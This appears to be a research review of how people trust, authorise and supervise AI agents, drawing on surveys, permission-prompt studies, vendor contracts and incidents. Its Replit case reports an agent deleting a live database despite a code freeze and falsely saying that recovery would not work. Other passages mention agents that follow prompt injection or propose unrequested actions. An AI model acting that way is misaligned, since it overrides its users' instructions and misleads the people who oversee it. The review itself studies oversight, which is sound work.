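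Trust in the agent had a much stronger link with delegation. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with an increase of 0.47 in how much of the task people wanted the agent to do. The figure for expected savings was 0.07, and concern about privacy had no measurable link. This is the best evidence in these studies that beliefs about an agent affect what people hand over. But the researchers asked how much people trusted the agent to complete the task, so the answers probably reflect views of its competence as much as anything the developer can guarantee. People may also have come to trust the agent because they already wanted to hand over the task.

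Many people may not know what access they have given an agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) argues that non-technical users lack the knowledge to configure the agent safely, and that security advice is often too technical to help them. This is plausible, and it fits the amount of unneeded data that Wu's participants shared. But ignorance can be hard to separate from an overestimate of how far developers control their models. A person may skip the list of permissions because they assume the company would not have chosen dangerous ones, in which case their belief about the company causes their ignorance.

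Expected compensation could matter most for payments. Among SEON's respondents who had an opinion, 65% thought the company behind an agent should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction that the agent completed, while 14% chose themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% the bank or card provider. However, people who think a company should pay don't necessarily expect that it will. A refund also does little for someone whose agent has leaked a private letter, so expected compensation is a weaker explanation for giving agents access to email than to credit cards.

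People may also rely on their own precautions. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used or tried to use OpenClaw. The users' concerns centred on the conditions they set for the agent, such as what it could access and when it had to ask permission, rather than the underlying model. This suggests that many of them thought safety depended on their own settings. But people who install an agent on their own computer and write about it online are probably more confident than most.

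Okta's finding that people are more willing when they can approve or undo an action also fits this explanation. Someone who believes they can stop a failure has less reason to care whether the developer can. The plan-then-execute experiment and Summer Yue's experience with her inbox give some reason to doubt that belief.

### Whether the belief itself changes the decision

No study seems to have isolated how believing that developers control their models affects people's decisions to give an agent access. Wu and colleagues varied the agent's requests, Pochampally and colleagues varied the task, and He and colleagues varied how much people could intervene. Wheeler and colleagues measured trust without varying it. They also asked whether people thought an agent might put its provider's business goals ahead of their needs, but that question concerns motives rather than developer control.

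Specialists' comments also don't show whether belief in a developer's control over its models affects decisions to grant access. One software practitioner quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentioned a vendor's reputation as a factor in granting permissions, but that reputation could be for honesty, customer service or accurate products rather than for controlling its models. In workplaces, the person using the agent may not be the one who decides what it can access, which makes the effect of any one person's belief even harder to trace.

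An experiment could test the belief's effect more directly by offering all participants the same email agent, with the same permissions, refund policy and approval steps. A randomly chosen half would also learn what the developer can and cannot guarantee. All participants would estimate how many of 1,000 such agents would cause a serious failure in a year, then choose whether to give the agent full, read-only or no access to an account with something real at stake.

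If the informed group gave higher estimates and granted less access, beliefs about developer control would be a likely cause of the reduced access. If their estimates rose but their choices stayed the same, convenience, expected refunds or confidence in their own supervision might matter more. The experimenters would also need to check that the information had not made people dislike the company or think the agent incompetent.

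Such an experiment should measure precautions as well as access. The "AutonoDrive" materials affected how closely drivers supervised the car but not how much they used the system. If people treat agents the same way, those who overestimate developer control might connect the same accounts as others but check less of what the agent does with them.

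## How people supervise an agent after giving it access

After connecting an account, a user can still stop an agent from doing harm. Many agents show a permission prompt before certain actions, asking the user to approve or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Confirmation and supervision work only if the user pays attention, and someone who overestimates developer control may see little reason to.

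### From the request to the decision

Suppose an accountant lets her email agent send only the messages she approves. An email that seems to come from a client asks for last year's tax return, and the agent drafts a reply with the file attached. The software holds the reply and shows her the recipient, subject line and attachment name.

The accountant reads or skims the request. She has to judge whether it fits the work she gave the agent and what will happen if she approves it. The email may be from a stranger using an address much like the client's, and she can't recall the tax return once it is sent. She approves or refuses, and may look in the sent folder later. At each step, she can rely on an assumption instead of checking.

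| Step | What she could check | What she might assume instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | The full address and the attachment | The agent would point out anything odd |
| Inferring the intent | Whether the client really asked for this file | The company trained the agent to ignore strangers |
| Inferring the consequence | Who would receive the file, and whether she could get it back | The company would not let the agent propose something dangerous |
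| Approving or refusing | Whether she still has any doubts | A failure is too unlikely to be worth a delay |
| Checking afterwards | The message the agent actually sent | The agent did what it reported |

People who quickly approve an agent's actions may be relying on assumptions about how the company trained or restricted it, which can overestimate the developer's control. They may also be relying on assumptions about the agent's competence or the accuracy of its reports. An observer couldn't tell which assumptions they were making from the quick approval alone.

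Some prompts also give users almost no information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and a user who can't read the script has to either refuse or trust that it is safe.

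### What software practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* gives the most detailed account of how people handle permission prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners about the patterns they had found. They screened out people who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 to answer the questions about permissions.

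Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave and 24.3% said they partly understood. Yet 62.6% doubted that agents do what they claim to be doing, so at least 41 people claimed full understanding and also had this doubt. The two answers are compatible, since someone who understands agents well may know that an agent's reports can be wrong. But the interviews suggest that much of this understanding covers only what people can see, such as changed files and logs. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all.

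The 107 respondents could choose several answers about how they handle permissions:

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Are more likely to grant access when they trust the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
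| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

The 57.0% figure is the survey's closest evidence that confidence in an agent's maker can replace inspection. However, the question didn't separate trust in the tool from trust in the vendor, or trust based on experience from trust based on reputation. Someone whose agent had worked well for a year could choose this answer without any view on what the developer can guarantee. Trusting an agent also didn't always mean believing what it reported. One interviewee trusted the tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

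People also became less careful for reasons that had little to do with the developer. One interviewee stopped caring about the requests once they began to look similar, and another said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. By contrast, 31.8% of respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which involves a belief about how likely it is to fail.

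Most respondents still had firm limits, and 58.9% would apparently turn down an email assistant. But they mostly knew agents as programming tools, which rarely need access to email, so they may have said no because the access seemed unnecessary rather than because it seemed risky.

Someone who approves prompts quickly may still be supervising the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results. In the survey of practitioners, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents while they worked, 52.3% checked the result at the end and 50.5% set limits beforehand, but 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring.

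All these answers are self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, social media and referrals, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Practitioners are also more likely than lay users to know how to read a command, run an agent in an isolated environment and restore a deleted file.

### Why a 93% approval rate is hard to interpret

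Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic attributes part of this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the rate at 97%.

Neither rate shows that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of requests, almost as many as a user who approved them all without reading them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. So users do push back in some situations, but a plan for a whole task also contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

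A better test is how people respond when a request is dangerous. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

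Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was promoting auto mode as a replacement for most prompts. The testers were working on projects that weren't their own, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. People are probably more careful with their own files. Still, the study suggests that prompts can offer much less protection than users expect. If the accountant expects to stop 95% of her agent's failures but stops 13.6%, a 3% yearly chance of harm falls only to about 2.6%.

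Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports from the same research that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, so they may have replaced approving each step with a different kind of supervision. Anthropic has since made automated checks the default on several plans, so the 93% and 97% figures describe a way of working that is becoming less common.

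### Approving actions that nobody requested

Lay users also approve actions they should question, even when the prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the US who did not work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions over a day that included a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond those tasks, and included reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

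One group of 34 people decided on every action. For another 44, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The remaining 35 first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

Participants approved 40.3% of the prompts for unrequested actions when they decided on every action, 46.1% when the model filtered the actions, and 66.8% when they had written their own rules. In the group that wrote rules, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of them, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

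The rules gave little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". This only postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, when they often said yes, though choosing "ask" may have felt cautious. Yan can't explain why they said yes more often than the other groups. The comparison is also uneven because this group saw prompts only for actions their own rules had set to "ask".

Approval fatigue can't explain much of this, since nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Participants who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the required ones but 40.3% of the unrequested ones, so they weren't simply clicking "allow". They averaged about eight seconds per prompt, and the prompts described each action in plain language.

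Some approvals were probably reasonable. Participants approved 98 of the 109 prompts to call the airport and confirm the flight, and many people would welcome this even if they hadn't asked for it. Other approvals are less likely to reflect what participants wanted. In the group with its own rules, 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one unrequested action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

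Participants in all three groups felt very much in control, although those who had written their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Yan did not ask participants what they thought the assistant's developer could guarantee. Some may have assumed that a finished product wouldn't ask to read private messages without a good reason, and others may not have cared, because the messages were imaginary.

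### Noticing a problem afterwards

Someone who approves quickly may plan to check the result later. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by having 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

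Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden faults, while the six beginners fixed 16.7%. Lay users who rely on checking an agent's work afterwards may therefore lack the skill to do so.

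Reminders and interruptions can help people notice problems with an agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 8.6% of those shown a static notice had noticed a problem, compared with 20.0% of those who received reminders and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert.

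Interrupting people with alerts helped most when they could easily check the agent's work. In a search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the static notice to 50% with the alerts. In an email task, where checking took more effort, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

People who trusted the AI to be correct during the task noticed a problem 7% of the time, compared with 23% of those with low trust. Trust may have made people less observant, but noticing a problem would also lower their trust. The trust question was about accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether beliefs about developer control follow the same pattern.

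Over months of real work, reviewers also seem to become more lenient towards agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Overall, 36.8% of their later reviews ended in approval, compared with 30.1% of their earlier ones. They also wrote fewer comments, falling from about 1.0 per review at the start to 0.8 at the end. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general.

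Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or habit made them less attentive. They favour habit combined with a growing workload, because they think reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. They acknowledge that a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly spend less time checking its work, and they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

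### Telling fatigue from an overestimate of control

Approval fatigue and overestimating developer control can both lead someone to approve a dangerous request too quickly, but they need different remedies. A tired user needs fewer prompts. For example, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. A user who thinks the company has already ruled out dangerous actions may approve the combined changes just as quickly. That user needs a more accurate idea of how often agents fail, which would do little for someone who knows the risk but has already answered 200 prompts that day. Limiting the agent's access helps both users because it doesn't depend on their attention.

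The two causes should produce different behaviour:

| Situation | Approval fatigue | Overestimate of developer control |
|---|---|---|
| First few prompts | The user reads carefully | The user approves quickly from the start |
| After many prompts | The user pays less attention | The user behaves much as before |
| After a long break | The user's attention recovers | The user still approves quickly |
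| When asked how often agents fail | The user may give an accurate estimate | The user's estimate is too low |
| After learning what the developer can't guarantee | The user still tires | The user reads more carefully |

An experiment could separate them by showing people one clearly dangerous request as either their third prompt or their sixtieth. The request would not run if approved. A random half of the participants would first learn about the limits of developer control, and everyone would estimate how often such agents fail, at the start and again at the end.

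If the informed group refused the third prompt more often, overestimating developers' control would be a likely cause of the early approvals. If people refused the sixtieth prompt less often than the third but still thought the agent was just as likely to fail, fatigue would be the better explanation. If they also thought failure was less likely, they might have concluded from dozens of harmless requests that the agent was safe, and showing them fewer prompts might not make them more careful.

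Anthropic's study included part of this experiment. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, and about 95% did after 50 or more prompts. If the testers in short and long sessions were otherwise alike, fatigue within the session explains only about 12 percentage points of the approvals. The early approvals must have had other causes. Some testers may have overestimated developer control, while others may have failed to understand the command, trusted the test environment or been used to approving prompts at work. Asking each tester how likely they thought the agent was to propose something dangerous would have helped separate these explanations.

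In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a visible failure seemed to restore attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the fault. The second figure comes from six people. Their attention may have lapsed within minutes, or a single success may have convinced them that the agent was reliable again.

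## How organisations buy agents and authorise their access

In a company, the person who answers an agent's permission prompts often didn't choose the agent or decide what it could access. A vendor, which may have built its agent on another developer's model, makes a claim about safety. A buyer reads the claim, security and legal staff review the product, and a manager authorises access before employees use it. Someone at any of these stages can overestimate how much control the developer has over the model, and people at later stages may unknowingly act on the mistake.

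### How a claim changes inside a company

Suppose a vendor truthfully tells an accounting firm that in the latest test of its email agent, 0.3% of prompt injection attacks succeeded. The firm's buyer summarises this for colleagues as "protected against prompt injection". Security staff check how the vendor stores data and how employees log in, legal staff check the contract, and both approve the purchase. The manager of the tax team sees the two approvals and gives the agent full access to the team's mail. Everyone has done their job reasonably well, but nobody has asked how often the agent would follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

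| Who | What they decide | What they might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Which agent to buy | A good test result means the failure can't happen |
| Security staff | Whether the product meets the firm's security rules | The developer has made the model safe, so only the software around it needs checking |
| Legal staff | Whether the contract is acceptable | Security staff have judged how likely a failure is |
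| Manager | What the agent can reach | Someone has checked that this much access is safe |
| Employee | Which tasks to give the agent and which actions to approve | The firm would not provide an unsafe agent |

Here the buyer and the security staff are wrong about the developer, while the others are wrong about their colleagues. The others could make that mistake without having any view on what a developer can guarantee.

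Several approvals can also look like stronger evidence than they are. Extra reviewers add much less protection if they tend to miss the same faults, as they probably will if they all rely on the same vendor test report.

The person who authorises access may not bear the loss either. If the agent sends a client's tax return to a stranger, the client loses their privacy and the firm may lose the client. The manager may lose very little, while their team saves time, so a manager who knew the true failure rate might still grant full access. Generous access in a company is therefore even weaker evidence of an overestimate than generous access to one's own mailbox.

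### Whether companies know what they have authorised

Many companies have rules for authorising AI's access to data but can't always say who authorised it. Belfiore (2026), in *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?*, reports a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security. Almost all the IT leaders surveyed (99.7%) said their company had a formal policy on what data AI could use, but only 36% could always find out who had approved a chatbot's access to sensitive data. Where a company can't trace an approval, it would be hard to find the right person to ask what they had believed about the product.

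Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 49% can audit every action an agent takes. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything those agents do.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 57% were moderately or highly confident in how their organisation limited what agents' identities could do, yet 74% said agents often received more access than they needed. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% gave both answers. These respondents may have trusted their organisation's system for setting limits while knowing that colleagues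 set the limits too loosely. Neither answer measures confidence in the developers' control over the models.

### Employees who connect agents themselves

An employee can also connect an agent without asking anyone, in which case no buyer or reviewer has considered the vendor's claims. Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust*, based on a survey of 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the US, the UK and France, warns that employees are giving agents access to work accounts and that many IT teams don't know about it. Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (November 2026) reports that 72% of businesses had a security incident in the past year related to agents' credentials or access. Dashlane sells a password manager to businesses, so it benefits when they worry about credentials.

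If the 72% comes from the 800 leaders, and they were a random sample, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. The definition of an incident matters more. A stolen token, a breach of company policy and an agent that deleted the wrong files could all count, but only the last necessarily involves a model behaving in a way its developer didn't want. Dashlane's title attributes the incidents to misplaced trust, but the number of incidents can't show whether anyone trusted the agents too much, because a company that understood and accepted the risks could have had just as many.

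Other surveys suggest that employees often bypass the approval process. *IA générative en entreprise* (Loupia, 2026) describes an April survey by the security company WatchGuard of 684 employees at small and medium-sized companies in eight countries. The survey found that 64% used AI tools that management had not approved, and that fewer than 30% of the organisations kept an inventory of such tools. Many of these tools may be chatbots that employees use to rewrite text, which is much less risky than giving an agent a password.

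In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 16% of employees said they shared login credentials and passwords with AI tools, 29% shared confidential company documents and 36% shared human resources information. Employees also connected AI tools directly to email, cloud storage and customer databases.

Many people were already careless with passwords, which is one reason to doubt that these employees are relying on the developer to control the agent. WatchGuard also found that 76% of employees reused passwords across accounts and 30% shared them, according to SC Media's *WatchGuard report highlights employee behavior risks for SMBs* (2026). Someone who shares a password to save time may treat an agent like anyone else who needs to log in. Telling this person about the limits of developer control might change little unless they also came to see the password as worth protecting.

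How an employee connects the agent also affects how much damage a mistake can do. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that people build inside customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's own credentials, and the company's usual controls on devices and identities miss them. If the employee can delete client records, an agent using their login can probably delete them too, even if it only needs to read them. The company could prevent this by giving the agent a separate, read-only credential, but only if someone there knows the agent exists.

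Shared logins also make failures harder to trace. More than two-thirds of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. If an agent deletes a file while using an employee's login, the company may blame the employee and never learn that the agent was unreliable.

### How confident security staff are

The people who review agents seem to doubt their own defences. In the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, only 7% believed their existing controls could stop a compromised agent from acting maliciously or in unintended ways. More than two-thirds suspected agents had already reached data they were not meant to access. Organisations estimated they would take 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent, and nearly a week to contain the incident and repair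 the damage.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives, found that 81% were concerned about AI having excessive access. Most of these surveys come from organisations with an interest in selling or promoting security, but a survey by O'Reilly, a technical publisher and training company, also found that security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*).

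Yet these doubts don't stop companies from giving agents access. *93% of Organizations Use or Plan to Use AI Agents* (Alger, 2026) describes a report in which 93% of organisations used or planned to use agents for sensitive security tasks such as resetting passwords. Only 32% were very confident that they could regain control if AI exposed an administrator's credentials. At least 61% must therefore have used or planned to use agents for these tasks without being very confident that they could recover. Some may have been fairly confident, and others may have thought the benefits worth the risk.

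These surveys cover a company's own controls, its employees or its ability to recover. No independent survey seems to have measured whether business buyers believe a vendor's safeguards can rule out a particular failure, or compared executives' views on this with those of technical staff. Low confidence in the company's own controls doesn't show whether buyers trust the vendor's, because a security officer who thinks the company's controls would fail might rely on the vendor's instead or might doubt both.

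The existing surveys can't be used to compare executives with technical staff, because the two groups answered different questions. Researchers could ask the buyer, the security reviewer, the manager and an employee at the same company how many of 1,000 agents like theirs would leak a client's data in a year. If the reviewer said 50 and the manager said none, the manager had probably not heard the reviewer's doubts before deciding what the agent could access.

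### What the contracts promise

A vendor usually promises much less in its contract than a buyer might infer from its product page. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, as of January 2026, make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit the customer's purpose and where a person should review them. The customer must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them. An accounting firm would therefore be responsible for deciding which of its agent's emails needed a human check, even if it assumed Anthropic had already done so.

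Anthropic also limits what a customer can recover after a failure. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic excludes lost profits, lost data and other consequential damages (indirect losses, such as a client leaving after a leak). Anthropic caps any remaining damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover specified losses or legal claims.

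OpenAI's business terms do not guarantee that the service will meet a customer's expectations, that content will be accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects, according to the clause quoted by ConductAtlas. A buyer who expects every fault to be fixed, as with ordinary software, has no promise of that in this clause. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Service Terms* did include an indemnity for Enterprise customers against claims that a model's output infringed someone's intellectual property, but it would not pay for the loss if an agent deleted the customer's files.

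In September 2026 OpenAI added terms for users who deploy autonomous agents, which it calls Dots. According to ConductAtlas's summary, users must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what the agents do, and they are liable for transactions the agents make on their behalf. The terms make users responsible for supervising the agents, even though most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

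A limit on liability can matter a great deal to a company's decision. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year for an agent that is worth $40,000 a year to it after the fee, and a serious failure would cost $2 million. (These figures are invented.)

| What the firm expects to recover after a failure | Highest yearly chance of failure at which the agent is worth having |
|---|---|
| The whole $2 million | Any |
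| One year's fees ($60,000) | 2.06% |
| Nothing | 2% |

A manager who expects full compensation has no financial reason to care how often the agent fails. If the contract caps compensation at one year's fees, the firm should be almost as careful as if it would recover nothing. It may recover nothing if the contract excludes the kind of loss it suffers.

Lawyers write these clauses for products that rarely fail as well as for products that often do, so the clauses are not an admission that AI developers lack control over their models. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* records that OpenAI excludes such damages for both parties, and that 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks (83%) have the same type of clause. A buyer who has seen the same wording in dozens of software contracts has little reason to read it as a warning about AI, and may reasonably ignore it when judging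 how often an agent will fail.

ConductAtlas notes that mandatory law in Europe or the UK could restrict Anthropic's liability cap and its exclusion of consequential damages. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. If an employee connects an agent through a personal account, the employer may have no contract with the vendor.

Nobody seems to have measured what business buyers think these contracts promise. The closest evidence is SEON's consumer survey, in which most people with an opinion wanted the company behind an agent to take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction. A business with its own lawyers may understand better than consumers what a vendor has agreed to, but the manager who authorises access may never have heard of the liability cap, even if the lawyers understand it.

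### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a database of executive contacts. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces a report on the incident, says that the app and its database both ran on Replit. Lemkin was the buyer, the manager and the user, so no security department reviewed his decision to use Replit's product.

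The agent had enough access to delete live data while it was developing the app. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes, but nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit then began separating development databases, where programmers try out changes, from production databases, which hold live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its system for restoring data and created a mode in which the agent can only plan.

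Lemkin's comments after the deletion suggest that he had expected Replit to have flaws but to obey a direct order. He wrote that he understood it to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", as quoted by The Stack, but asked how anyone could use it for live systems if it ignored all orders and deleted the database. His shock doesn't show how likely he had thought a failure was, because people can be shocked by an event they knew had a 1% chance of happening.

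Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that separating the databases would prevent a repeat "categorically". An access limit like this can justify such a strong promise if Replit built it correctly. A customer who assumed the limit was already in place would have overestimated Replit's existing safeguards, but would presumably have been right that Replit could have added it earlier.

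The record therefore shows a missing access limit and suggests too much reliance on an instruction, but it does not show that Lemkin overestimated developer control. The exclusive report warns that people who build software by describing it to an AI may overestimate what coding agents can do, but that belief concerns the agents' abilities, not what a developer can guarantee.

The agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data would not work, but he recovered it, so the loss was smaller than it first appeared. Users who ask an agent what protection its vendor provides can evidently get a wrong answer.

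### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. Binance says the attack included a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the use of an internal AI tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The hackers had also compromised an employee's computer, according to *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026).

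The AI tool was Binance's own, so Binance was not simply relying on a vendor's claims about a finished product, although the model inside it may have come from another company. The reports of the theft establish that attackers turned a tool with useful access against its owner, but not that anyone at Binance thought a developer could prevent this, or that the model did something its developer had trained it not to do. If the attackers gave the tool orders through an employee's account, even a model that always obeyed its authorised user might have obeyed them. In that case, better control over the model's behaviour would have helped only if the model could also detect that an impostor was giving the orders.

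Binance's response mostly concerned access. It rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). This fits a failure to protect or limit credentials better than an overestimate of developer control, but a company would probably withdraw exposed credentials after any theft. The response can't show how much access the AI tool needed, or whether Binance had given it more.

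Binance seems to have borne most of the loss itself. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said by early November that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets. If that refers to the full $6.34 billion, about $127 million was still missing. Few companies could cover a $6.34 billion loss, and a contract that capped damages at a year's fees would have covered almost none of it.

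## Which kinds of communication correct the belief

A message about the limits of developer control can make people's stated beliefs more accurate without changing their decisions. For example, someone who learns that companies can't rule out prompt injection might raise their estimate of how often agents fail, but still connect their mailbox because they are in a hurry. A message can also change people's decisions without making them better at telling risky requests from safe ones, as when someone becomes so wary that they refuse everything an agent asks for.

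### Refusing more and choosing better

Suppose email agents make 100 requests to a group of users. Of these, 20 would do harm, such as sending a tax return to a stranger, and 80 would be useful. The users might see no message, a general warning that AI agents can make mistakes, or a specific notice stating who would receive the file and whether they could get it back. (All the figures are invented.)

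| | No message | General warning | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved (of 20) | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| Useful requests approved (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 52 (65%) | 72 (90%) |
| Gap between the two approval rates | 5 points | 5 points | 60 points |
| Share of approved requests that are harmful | 19% | 19% | 8% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 60 | 86 |

The general warning lowers the approval rates for harmful and useful requests by 30 percentage points each. It doesn't help users tell the two apart any better, and 19% of what they approve is still harmful. The specific notice does help them do so, and they refuse most of the harmful requests while still approving nearly all the useful ones.

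The general warning might still be worth giving. It prevents six harmful actions but loses 24 useful ones, so it is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than four times as much harm as a useful one does good, as a leaked tax return easily could. But the specific notice prevents more harm and loses fewer useful actions, so it is better however harm and benefit are weighed.

A trial has to include safe requests as well as harmful ones. If researchers counted only harmful requests, the general warning would appear to work, and a message telling people to refuse everything would appear to work best.

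No published trial seems to have tested how telling people what a developer can't guarantee affects their beliefs, decisions and judgement. Existing trials mostly measure whether people accept wrong answers, resist persuasion or approve particular actions. Their results may not apply to beliefs about developer control, for reasons that depend on the kind of message.

### General disclaimers

Many chatbots display a line saying that they can make mistakes, to remind people of this just as they are about to accept an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a similar line with 400 people in the US. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and earned a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers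 had arranged for much of the advice to be wrong.

One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw advice with the most uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

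| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer worked much better here than the invented general warning because people resisted more of the bad advice while still following the good advice. With the highlighting, they tended to follow less of both.

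However, the disclaimer's success may not be reliable. The improvement in its ratio was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons in the study, so it could easily be due to chance. On the bean-counting task, the disclaimer had no clear benefit. When Bo and colleagues counted people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer reduced the share who followed good advice from 80% to 74% and the share who followed bad advice from 61% to 53%, which is much closer to the effect of the invented warning.

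The experiment also lasted only about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, and suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some users read a disclaimer as a sign of openness and trust the system more.

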